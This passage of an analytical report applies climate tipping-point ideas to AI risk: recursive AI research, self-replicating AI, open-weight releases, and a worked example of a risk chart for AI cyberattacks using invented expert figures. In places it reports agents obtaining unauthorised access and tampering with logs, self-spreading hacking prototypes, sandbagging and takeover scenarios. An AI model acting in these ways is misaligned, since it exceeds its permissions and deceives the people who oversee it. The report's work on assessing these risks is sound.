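| Cyberattacks by people using AI | – | Success on a hardened network without human defenders | Attacks on governments; AI's share unknown | OpenAI: Critical | Nine loss models, not ready for use in decisions |
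| Agents acting beyond their instructions | – | – | Hugging Face breach and several others | – | – |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large effect that mostly faded within months | – | – | – | – |
| Gradual loss of human control | – | – | – | – | – |
| Conflict between states | – | – | – | – | – |

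## Theory applied to AI: which risks could be self-amplifying or irreversible

A steep rise in risk isn't enough to make something a tipping element. As with the climate examples, the table shows separate assessments of abruptness, self-amplification and irreversibility for three AI developments that could look like points of no return.

| Development | Abrupt? | Self-amplifying? | Irreversible? |
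|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Only if the feedback becomes strong and fast | Yes, but probably too weakly so far to sustain itself | Not by itself, since developers can stop the work |
| AI systems that copy themselves | Depends on how fast they spread | Yes, and growth sustains itself if each copy makes more than one new copy before someone removes it | Perhaps, if a few surviving copies can start again |
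| Public release of a model's weights | Yes, access can change within a day | No | Yes |

### How gains in AI research add up

Developers use AI to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, so a better model can help build its successor. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

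The simplest arithmetic for this feedback is the same as for melting sea ice. Suppose a new method speeds up AI research by some amount, and a share g of each gain comes back as a further gain. As a multiple of the first gain,

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − g)

If the first gain is 10 units, the sums work out as follows:

| g | Gains in the next three rounds | Total, including the first 10 | Multiple of the first gain |
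|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2, 0.4, 0.08 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8, 6.4, 5.12 | 50 | 5 |

As g approaches 1, the rounds hardly shrink and the total grows without limit. At g = 0.99 the multiple is 100. Near the threshold, small errors in measuring g therefore produce large errors in the multiple. If a researcher estimates g at 0.8 and the true value could be from 0.7 to 0.9, the multiple could be from 3.3 to 10. As with the ice, the process sustains itself only if g reaches 1. Below that, the feedback makes progress more responsive to new researchers and chips, but it can't keep progress accelerating without them.

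The formula leaves out how long each round of feedback takes. At g = 0.8, the total reaches about 90% of its final value after ten rounds. That would take five years if each round required a new model that took six months to build, but ten weeks if developers could improve the same model every week. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. He also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches infinity at a fixed date.

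The formula also treats g as constant, although AI may help with only part of the work. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises the figure only to 1.98. The figure can never exceed 2, because the other process still needs as much computing power as before. The paper calls such a burst of progress a "growth spurt".

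The easiest improvements may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that several observers think AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then started from a version that people had already heavily optimised and made only small further gains, according to The Decoder.

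### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. In their simplified model, the answer depends on three quantities:

- how much extra research effort improves algorithms
- how much a more capable AI model adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms raise an AI model's capability

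Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1.

That product corresponds to g. Let a be the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and a₀ the part that comes from hiring people and buying chips. Feedback adds ga, so a = a₀ + ga, which rearranges to a = a₀/(1 − g). This holds only if the elasticities stay constant and the loop has had time to settle.

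Cunningham and colleagues set the first elasticity to 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

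The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. Dividing 9% by 15% gives a g of about 0.6, enough to make long-run progress about 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback.

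Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The highest figure in a METR survey of technical workers was a twofold gain. If that were the true gain, g would be about 0.3 and the multiple about 1.4. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power.

Other uncertainties could put the loop above the threshold. The 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, each of those points added about 19%, which is more than the 15% required. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of progress at the frontier range from algorithms becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year to 10 times. With research effort still tripling, these would put the threshold at about 18% and 7% respectively. So it is a reasonable best guess that the loop is still too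 weak, but the data don't establish it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also cite a comparison of AI research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

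In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A doubling corresponds to g = 0.5 in the formula. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which would imply a g of about 0.47 if AI caused the whole increase and the loop had settled. The two findings are compatible, and both suggest feedback that matters but doesn't yet sustain itself.

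Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more worried about what would happen once AI could do all of the research. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research effort, which they call r, were above 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

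Those conditions are hard to meet. Chan and colleagues accept that limited data, new kinds of task that resist automation, or training runs of three months or more could slow the loop. Computing power may be the biggest obstacle. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion.

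Chan and colleagues also think that AI's contribution is below the threshold but likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers agree partly because they share a source.

A strong loop wouldn't necessarily raise every risk. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but much more slowly at messier work. The risk of cyberattacks might then rise much faster than risks that depend on laboratory skill.

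The loop is not irreversible in itself, because a company can stop its training runs, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026. But a rapid loop could produce systems that people can no longer control. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase this risk.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An AI system that copied itself from one computer to another would have a clearer threshold. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the average total number of copies, including the original, is 1/(1 − R), the same formula as before. With R = 0.8, that average is five. If R is above 1, the copies can keep multiplying until they run out of suitable computers.

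R depends on defenders as well as on the AI. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days. If defenders remove copies after eight days on average, R is 0.8, but if they take twelve days, R is 1.2. The same model could therefore spread when defences are poor but not when they are good. The capability score that marks the threshold varies with the defences, just as the amount of deforestation that marks the Amazon's tipping point varies with other conditions.

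An outbreak with R above 1 isn't necessarily permanent, because defenders could respond faster and push R back down. Removing every copy is harder than slowing the spread. If there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, there is still a 63% chance that they miss at least one. That copy might restart the outbreak unless defenders have closed the weaknesses it uses.

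Evidence that current systems could do this comes mainly from research prototypes. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes one that breaks into computers and uses their graphics chips to run the AI model that plans the next break-in. This shows that the parts can work together, but its R on the open internet, where people would try to stop it, is unknown. Chan and colleagues connect the danger to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents obtained unauthorised internet access and tried to tamper with records of their actions. They say more capable systems might form lasting networks outside anyone's control.

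### Releasing a model's weights

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, the developer can't withdraw them. This makes a release harder to reverse than the loss of an ice sheet, which shows hysteresis but could in principle be undone by enough cooling.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but it isn't self-amplifying. The file doesn't copy itself, one download doesn't cause another the way dark ocean exposed by melting ice causes more melting, and the model doesn't improve by being stored on more computers. People may share it, adapt it or use it to build a better model, and a rival may respond with a release of its own. Those are real feedbacks, but the release would be just as irreversible without them. If 10,000 people downloaded the file and nobody passed it on, the developer still couldn't recall it.

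Releasing a model's weights therefore calls for a different kind of caution from the loss of an ice sheet. The point of no return comes when somebody publishes the files, so researchers don't have to look for early-warning signals or estimate a critical temperature to find it. The developer can decide not to cross that point, unless somebody steals the weights first, but the consequences of crossing it are uncertain.

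An irreversible model release also doesn't necessarily cause irreversible harm. Suppose a model can find a flaw in widely used software. The model will always be available, but it becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix the flaw. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity can eventually recover from and those that permanently destroy its prospects. A released model could contribute to either, or to neither, so the fact that nobody can recall the weights is not enough reason for a panel to colour an ember purple.

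But the two developments can combine. The self-spreading prototype runs on an open-weight model, so an irreversible release can supply the model that a self-amplifying process needs.

### Sudden takeover and slow erosion

Some philosophers and theorists have applied tipping points to AI catastrophe as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh takes the idea of critical thresholds partly from Lenton and colleagues' 2008 paper on climate tipping elements.

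The decisive account assumes that one AI system can reach most of the world's infrastructure and that nothing stops it from repeatedly using its resources to gain more. The accumulative account, which doesn't require superintelligence, assumes that harms from many AI systems make one another worse and that society recovers less well from each new harm.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake media have destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into power grids. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official information, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The collapse is abrupt but follows a gradual decline. In the fold model, the slow damage moves society closer to the boundary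 between two states, so a smaller shock can push it across.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves others to estimate the thresholds. She says researchers still need to build models of these feedbacks and test them against historical data and experiments. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies later recovered, so it is weak evidence that such a shock would cause permanent collapse.

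Better evidence would be power grids, hospitals or markets taking longer to recover from each similar attack. Slower recovery could have other causes, such as maintenance cuts, so researchers would also need to look at places that used little AI. No one has published such evidence for a global threshold, and the decisive account has no direct data either. Kasirzadeh's contrast is still useful because it shows how a society could collapse suddenly even if no single AI system suddenly became more dangerous.

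### A model of jumps and extreme losses

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to connect thresholds to the size of losses. His model has a randomly varying quantity, α, which might stand for computing power, an AI system's independence or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. The system stays safe unless α exceeds a critical value, at which point it jumps to a harmful state. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and that losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous ones make up much of the total.

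The argument depends on the assumption that the harmful state becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold from above, which doesn't happen in his own example. The example is a landscape with the formula x³ − αx, in which the system settles at the bottom of a valley. For positive α, the bottom is at x = √(α/3), so just above the threshold at α = 0, both x and the loss are close to zero. Below the threshold there is no valley, so the example also lacks the safe state that the model requires.

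If the loss is x², it equals α/3, and a loss of 1,000 requires α to reach 3,000. We could infer almost nothing about the chance of such a loss from the crossing of the threshold alone. If the loss were 1/α, any value of α between 0 and 0.001 would cause a loss of more than 1,000. A loss ten times as large would be only about a tenth as likely, and the average loss would be infinite. The heavy tail would then come from assuming that a system barely past the threshold does more harm than one far beyond it, which Perrier gives no reason to expect of AI.

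He offers no data and acknowledges that the meaning of α is an open question. Heavy-tailed losses from AI incidents wouldn't confirm the model, because they can arise without a threshold. For example, losses from cyberattacks can vary enormously because several uncertain factors multiply together.

### Systems that change while researchers study them

Researchers can estimate a threshold for the Greenland ice sheet because physical equations describe how ice melts and flows, and because the ice sheet has been through earlier warm periods. The physics of ice was the same 400,000 years ago as it is today, so those periods are relevant evidence, although the estimates are still wide. No comparable equations describe how a better AI model changes a company, a criminal group or a government. The record for AI is also only a few years long, and the systems have changed greatly in that time.

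The research loop shows the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, made before coding agents became common. They also assume that progress had been growing at a steady rate, and they expect this assumption to fail if the feedback becomes strong. The method would therefore become less reliable as the feedback strengthened, which is when people would most need it.

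Experts do not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. More data may not settle the disagreement, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same measurements differently. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

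People also respond to what researchers find. An ice sheet melts the same way whether or not anyone publishes a forecast, but a company that reads about a dangerous feedback can slow its research, hide its data or try to get ahead of its rivals, and governments can require outside checks. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such responses could keep a loop below its threshold or push it over, so the accuracy of an estimate of g partly depends on what people do after reading it.

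AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists because they can experiment on the system itself, which nobody can do with ice sheets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power to see which resource limits progress. But the results would describe one company's models and working methods at one time, and the company might replace both within a year.

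## Drawing an ember chart for AI: a worked example and its difficulties

No one seems to have published a burning-ember diagram for AI. Several charts have some of the parts, such as colours for levels of risk or a scale of capability, but none combines them with criteria for each colour and a rating of the experts' confidence. An invented example, for cyberattacks by people who use AI, shows what making such a chart would require.

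### The nearest relatives

A figure in a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety looks most like an ember chart. Grey and Segerie (2024), in *Chapter 02*, show risk rising with an AI system's performance and with its generality, meaning the range of things it can do. Depending on how AI develops, the world might spend a long time exposed to possible catastrophes or suddenly face risks to humanity's survival. Grey and Segerie call the curves and colours illustrative in the caption, and do so again in the 2025 edition.

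*AI Systems of Concern* (2023) has a similar sketch, with capability on one axis and "property X" on the other. Property X stands for traits such as acting like an agent and planning far ahead. The sketch isn't based on measurements either, but it illustrates how developers could limit the danger by capping either quantity. A capability score alone may therefore not show how dangerous a system is.

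The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the yellow zone for cyber offence, but most did for persuasion. The framework calls for routine release in green, controlled release in yellow, and a halt to development or release in red, whereas the IPCC leaves the response to governments. The laboratory's summary table has no scale of capability, so a reader can't see how much more capable a model would have to be to enter the next zone.

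The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, presents its evidence mainly in prose. It distinguishes risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe. This distinction is close to the IPCC's line between white and yellow, but the report doesn't chart the risks against capability.

The closest match in substance to an ember chart for AI is a curve in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the pilot for the cyberattack models described earlier. The curve plots how likely a criminal group is to create and deploy working malware against the hardest task that the group's AI can solve. Difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team needed, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The researchers gave the experts a figure of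 25% for a group without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Test results determine where real models fall along this curve, but its height comes from a two-hour workshop in which seven people answered every question. The curve also covers only one step of an attack. Even so, a panel could turn a curve like this into an ember fairly directly by deciding how much harm each colour stands for.

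### An axis and criteria for the colours

The example uses a score for one domain, called the cyber horizon here. It is a 50% time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks only. The axis runs from 1 to 1,000 hours, and each doubling takes up the same space.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets three main requirements for a test that stands in for risk. The best models must score well below the maximum, other researchers must accept the test as meaningful, and its tasks must resemble what attackers do. Murray and colleagues also want tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, so that an expert can infer from a model's success on one hard task what else it could probably do. A cyber horizon meets most of these requirements, as long as someone keeps adding longer tasks.

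The panel then writes criteria for the colours. These are invented:

| Colour | Criterion for cyberattacks by people who use AI |
|---|---|
| White | Investigators can't attribute any harm to the attackers' use of AI |
| Yellow | Investigators can show, with at least medium confidence, that some harmful attacks succeeded because of AI |
| Red | AI adds at least 50% to the world's yearly losses from cyberattacks |
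| Purple | AI makes those losses at least five times as large, and defenders can't bring them back down within a few years |

Assigning red or purple requires a comparison with the losses that would occur without AI. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 50% increase would probably mean at least $100 billion. A panel that chose a 20% increase as the threshold would turn the bar red earlier on the same evidence.

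Next, the organisers collect the evidence in a shared table. Each entry should give the model, its harness, the safeguards, whether anyone was defending the target, and whether the result shows a capability or actual harm. Without these details, an expert could easily mistake success on an undefended test network for success against a real company.

The organisers can also check whether reviewers scrutinise what they receive. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he disputed all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but other panels could easily repeat the test.

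### From five judgements to one transition

Five fictional experts estimate where the bar should turn from yellow to red. They answer the question "If criminals could use such a model without any safeguards, at what cyber horizon would the risk become high?" Each expert privately gives a lower value, a best estimate and an upper value, with reasons. They set the range so that they see a 10% chance that the answer lies below it and a 10% chance that it lies above it.

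The experts then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them and answer again. All the values are invented:

| Expert | First round: lower, best, upper (hours) | Second round: lower, best, upper (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 80 | 20, 40, 80 |
| B | 40, 80, 160 | 40, 80, 160 |
| C | 10, 20, 80 | 10, 20, 80 |
| D | 160, 640, 2,560 | 80, 160, 640 |
| E | 40, 80, 160 | 20, 80, 160 |

D first counted only attacks that AI carries out alone, so D lowers all three values after learning that the ember also covers criminals who use AI as an assistant. E lowers one value after C argues that a skilled criminal could take over wherever the AI gets stuck. There is evidence that models do get stuck. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that models typically solved a hacking problem on the first try or not at all, and failed to change their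 approach after an error.

C's and D's best estimates still differ by a factor of eight. The IPCC's land panel would have kept talking until it agreed on a range. This example instead follows the procedure used for the malware pilot, in which participants use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the organisers then combine their estimates mathematically.

To combine the experts' estimates, the organisers work out the probability each expert would give that the risk is already high at a given horizon. This probability is 10% at the expert's lower value, 50% at the best estimate and 90% at the upper value. Between each pair of neighbouring points, it rises by the same amount each time the horizon doubles. It falls to zero at half the lower value and reaches 100% at twice the upper value.

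For expert C, 40 hours is one doubling above the best estimate and one below the upper value, so the chance is 70%. The other chances at 40 hours are 50% for A, 10% for B, 0% for D and 30% for E. The average of all five is 32%. The same calculation at other horizons gives:

| Cyber horizon | Average chance that the risk is already high |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% |
| 20 hours | 14% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
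| 80 hours | 58% |
| 160 hours | 86% |
| 320 hours | 94% |

Suppose the panel decided beforehand that a transition runs from a 20% to an 80% chance. The bar then starts turning red at about 25 hours and is fully red at about 140, with a midpoint of about 65. With the first-round answers, the transition would have run from 28 to 190 hours, so the discussion narrowed it somewhat.

The panel also has to rate its confidence. It should probably choose "low", because no controlled trial has measured how much AI helps criminals break into networks, and because C and D still disagree so widely. The panel could make a safer claim by running the transition from a 10% chance to a 90% chance, but the range would then be about 16–230 hours, which is much less useful. Publishing the five sets of values beside the bar would let readers see how much the panel's members disagree.

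Expert A's narrow range is not enough reason to give A's estimate extra weight, because A may be overconfident. Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's ought to be less sure and give wider ranges. When Murray and colleagues checked this among their nine cybersecurity experts, the correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of the expert's range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were probably overconfident.

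Alternatively, the organisers can ask the experts how much harm they expect at each of several capability levels, without mentioning colours, and then find where the answers cross the criterion for red. This separates the experts' factual judgements from the panel's choice of criterion, but it takes far more work. For a single ransomware scenario, each of the nine experts had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The simpler question requires only 18 numbers per expert for a whole ember with two levels of safeguards.

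### The same risk with weak and strong safeguards

The IPCC's ocean report shows its embers twice, once with little adaptation and once with as much as possible. A chart for AI could likewise show the cyber ember with weak safeguards and with strong ones. The weak version would assume that anyone can use the most capable models for hacking. The strong version would assume that developers of closed models refuse hacking requests from the public, monitor accounts, reserve the full cyber capabilities for vetted users, and give defenders access before anyone else.

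Safeguards mainly change who gets to use the model. The experts in the malware pilot estimated only the chance of success for attackers who already had access. Let s be that chance, b the chance of success without the model, and a the share of attackers who get access. The overall success rate is then

as + (1 − a)b

With the pilot's figures of 65% for s and 25% for b, safeguards that keep out four attackers in five would hold the success rate to 33%. But the attackers who are kept out might use an older open-weight model instead. If that model gave them a 35% chance of success, the overall rate would be 41%. The panel therefore has to state its assumptions about open-weight models as well as closed ones.

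Suppose the five experts answer the question again for strong safeguards, assuming that open-weight models follow the closed ones at about today's distance. These are their invented second-round values:

| Expert | Lower, best, upper (hours) |
|---|---|
| A | 80, 160, 640 |
| B | 160, 320, 640 |
| C | 20, 40, 160 |
| D | 320, 640, 2,560 |
| E | 80, 320, 1,280 |

C expects criminals to turn to open-weight models and so raises the values less than the others do. Combining the judgements as before gives a transition at about 85–640 hours, with a midpoint of 260. That is four times the midpoint for weak safeguards, or two doublings. If cyber horizons doubled every four months, strong safeguards would delay the middle of the transition by eight months. Defenders could do a lot in that time, but the risk would still become high unless their work changed the bar itself.

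To complete the drawing, suppose that with weak safeguards the bar turns yellow at 3–12 hours and purple at 300–1,000 hours. With strong safeguards it turns yellow at 6–40 hours, and the experts decline to say where it would turn purple. The two bars then look like this, with the most capable systems at the top:

| Cyber horizon | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Purple | Red (purple not assessed) |
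| 500 hours | Red turning purple | Yellow turning red |
| 200 hours | Red | Yellow turning red |
| 60 hours | Yellow turning red | Yellow |
| 20 hours | Yellow | White turning yellow |
| 5 hours | White turning yellow | White |
| 1 hour | White | White |

Both bars should be grey above 1,000 hours. Zommers and colleagues use grey this way when they compare IPCC embers, to mark temperatures that a report didn't assess. A real chart would also have lines for the best closed and open models. This example should leave them out, because showing real models against invented colours could look like a finding.

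### An outcome that has no place on the axis

A cyberattack that shuts down electricity and payments in several countries for weeks would be a high-impact outcome of unknown likelihood. It would depend on hidden links between networks, the attackers' aims and luck, as well as on the AI.

Suppose the panel asks at what cyber horizon the yearly chance of such an attack would exceed 1%. One expert says 10 hours and another says 1,000. A third thinks it would never happen, and the last two refuse to answer. On a scale of doublings, the two numbers average 100 hours, which none of the experts proposed. A symbol at that height would suggest that the attack is unlikely below 100 hours, although one expert thinks the chance would pass 1% at 10 hours.

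The panel could instead put a hatched strip of uniform width and shade beside the bar. Its label might read "Multi-country shutdown: possible, likelihood unknown, no position on this scale". A note would give a storyline for the attack. If the experts agreed that the outcome becomes more likely as capability increases, an arrow could show the direction without marking a starting point.

Some readers will take the strip as a warning that disaster is close at every level, and others will ignore it because it never changes. But leaving the outcome off the chart would suggest that the panel had judged it negligible. The panel should therefore use the strip only for outcomes where the experts have tried and failed to give probabilities. If the experts can agree on a lower bound, the panel should print that number.

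### Objections to an AI ember

Two models with the same cyber horizon can differ in how dangerous they are. The horizon measures what a model can do alone, but a criminal may care more about how well it assists a person. Liu and colleagues test the two abilities separately, using short hacking puzzles for assistance and complete attacks for what a model can do alone. Models also differ in price, and more attackers can afford one that costs a tenth as much to run. The two bars account for differences in safeguards, but not for differences in assistance or price.

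A partial answer is that temperature doesn't determine the risk by itself either, and the embers are still a useful summary. But the differences in risk among models with similar horizons have to be small compared with the change in risk across a transition. The panel could test this by measuring how much several such models help human attackers in the same trial. If the results varied as much among those models as between models whose horizons are several doublings apart, the panel should choose another axis.

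Models may also outgrow the tests before the next edition. At one doubling every four months, horizons grow eightfold in a year. If the best model had a horizon of 40 hours, a chart meant to last a year would need tasks of at least 320 hours. Such tasks are slow to build, as AISI found with its hardened network. The scale in the malware pilot of March 2025 ended at five and a half hours. About a year later a model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, though the two times aren't strictly comparable.

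With grey shading, the panel at least avoids claiming knowledge beyond its tests. The organisers can also hold back some unsolved tasks for later, and test a few models on both the old and new tasks to link the scales. If a model can do all the reserved tasks too, none of this helps, and the panel would have to publish a lower bound for that model instead of a position.

Critics could also object that any evidence on AI goes out of date within months. Murray and colleagues accept this for trials of how much a particular model helps people, which is partly why they prefer benchmarks. The Shanghai researchers placed every model they tested in the green zone for cyber offence in July 2025. By February 2026 Liu and colleagues had tested 13 newer models, added 17 more complex attack scenarios and left the zones out of their overview table.

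An ember should stay valid for longer than a judgement that a particular model is safe, which goes out of date when the developer releases a stronger one. The statement "the risk becomes high at about 65 hours" can remain true while the line for the best model moves up the chart. The ember will still go out of date eventually, because companies fix their systems and criminals learn new methods. Each bar therefore needs a date, and the panel should say which changes would make it reconsider the colours.

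Some of the people who know most about these models work for the companies that sell them. Suppose expert D is employed by a developer. Without D's values, the weak-safeguard transition would run from about 22 to 106 hours, with a midpoint of 50 instead of 65. At the assumed rate of progress, the two midpoints are about six weeks apart, so including D would make little difference in this case. Publishing the result with and without such experts would let readers check how much they affect it.

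Excluding developers' staff entirely would also deprive the panel of their knowledge of unreleased models. They could instead present their evidence and answer questions without giving estimates. A larger panel would reduce any one employer's influence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts from universities, industry, governments and civil society in 37 countries. Even a panel of that size would not correct a bias that most experts share.

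The objection best supported by the climate experience is that people will treat the edge of a colour as a target. A developer might announce that its model has a horizon of 24 hours, so it is just short of the red. It might also test the model with a poor harness to lower its score. Models can also deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging).

The numbers behind the bar are good evidence against the developer's claim. At 25 hours, where the colour begins to change, the experts already see a 20% chance that the risk is high. At 50 hours, the chance is close to 40%. Printing these chances beside the colours would make it harder to present 24 hours as safe. To discourage low scores, outside testers would have to choose the harness themselves and use the best one they can find.

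Governments that want a firm limit could also base it on harm instead of capability. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite this rule as a model for AI. Estimates of harm from AI are still far too rough for such a limit, so for now governments would probably have to set limits on capability and label them clearly as policy choices.

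### Who could produce the chart, and how often

A panel that draws embers needs access to test results, independence from developers and enough standing for governments to take notice. Developers have the best access but are the least independent. AISI has strong evidence on cyberattacks, but it belongs to one government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has shown that a single institution can test many models and assign colours, although another institution might set the boundaries between colours differently.

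*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that thresholds should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion about a model. To test an ember chart against this standard, two panels could work separately from the same evidence table and publish both bars. If one bar turned red at 65 hours and the other at 300, readers would know not to rely on either.

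The *International AI Safety Report* could probably start on an ember chart soonest. Its expert advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but the independent experts who write it have full control of the content. They could publish an ember without the government approval that the IPCC's 2007 report needed. However, governments can more easily ignore a chart they never approved.

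The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is another candidate. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its task is to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy, much as the IPCC does for climate change. It would have more formal standing than the other groups, but it would depend on testing institutes and developers for most of the evidence. It would also have to decide early whether governments can remove a diagram they dislike.

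Any international panel would first have to agree on which embers to draw. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares existing ways of classifying AI risks, and they don't match. China's framework separates risks within the technology, risks in its use, and wider knock-on effects, while developers mostly sort risks by dangerous capability. The survey of 272 experts doesn't provide an obvious shortlist either. When each expert chose three main concerns from 24 risks, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when experts in each field rated severity.

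It would be sensible for testing institutes to measure where models are on the axis and for the international panel to set the colours, with an independent moderator running the elicitation. Institutes could then update the lines for the best closed and open models every few months. The colours would change less often, because rounds of expert estimates take weeks or months and would be hard to organise more than once a year.

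Updating the chart yearly may still be too slow. In the example with weak safeguards, the change from yellow to red covers about two and a half doublings, or ten months at the assumed rate, so the best model could be below the start of the transition in one edition and beyond its end in the next. The *International AI Safety Report* already has updates between editions, such as the October 2025 update on capabilities and risks. An ember panel could also publish an update whenever a model's horizon enters a transition, and reconsider the colours before the model leaves it.
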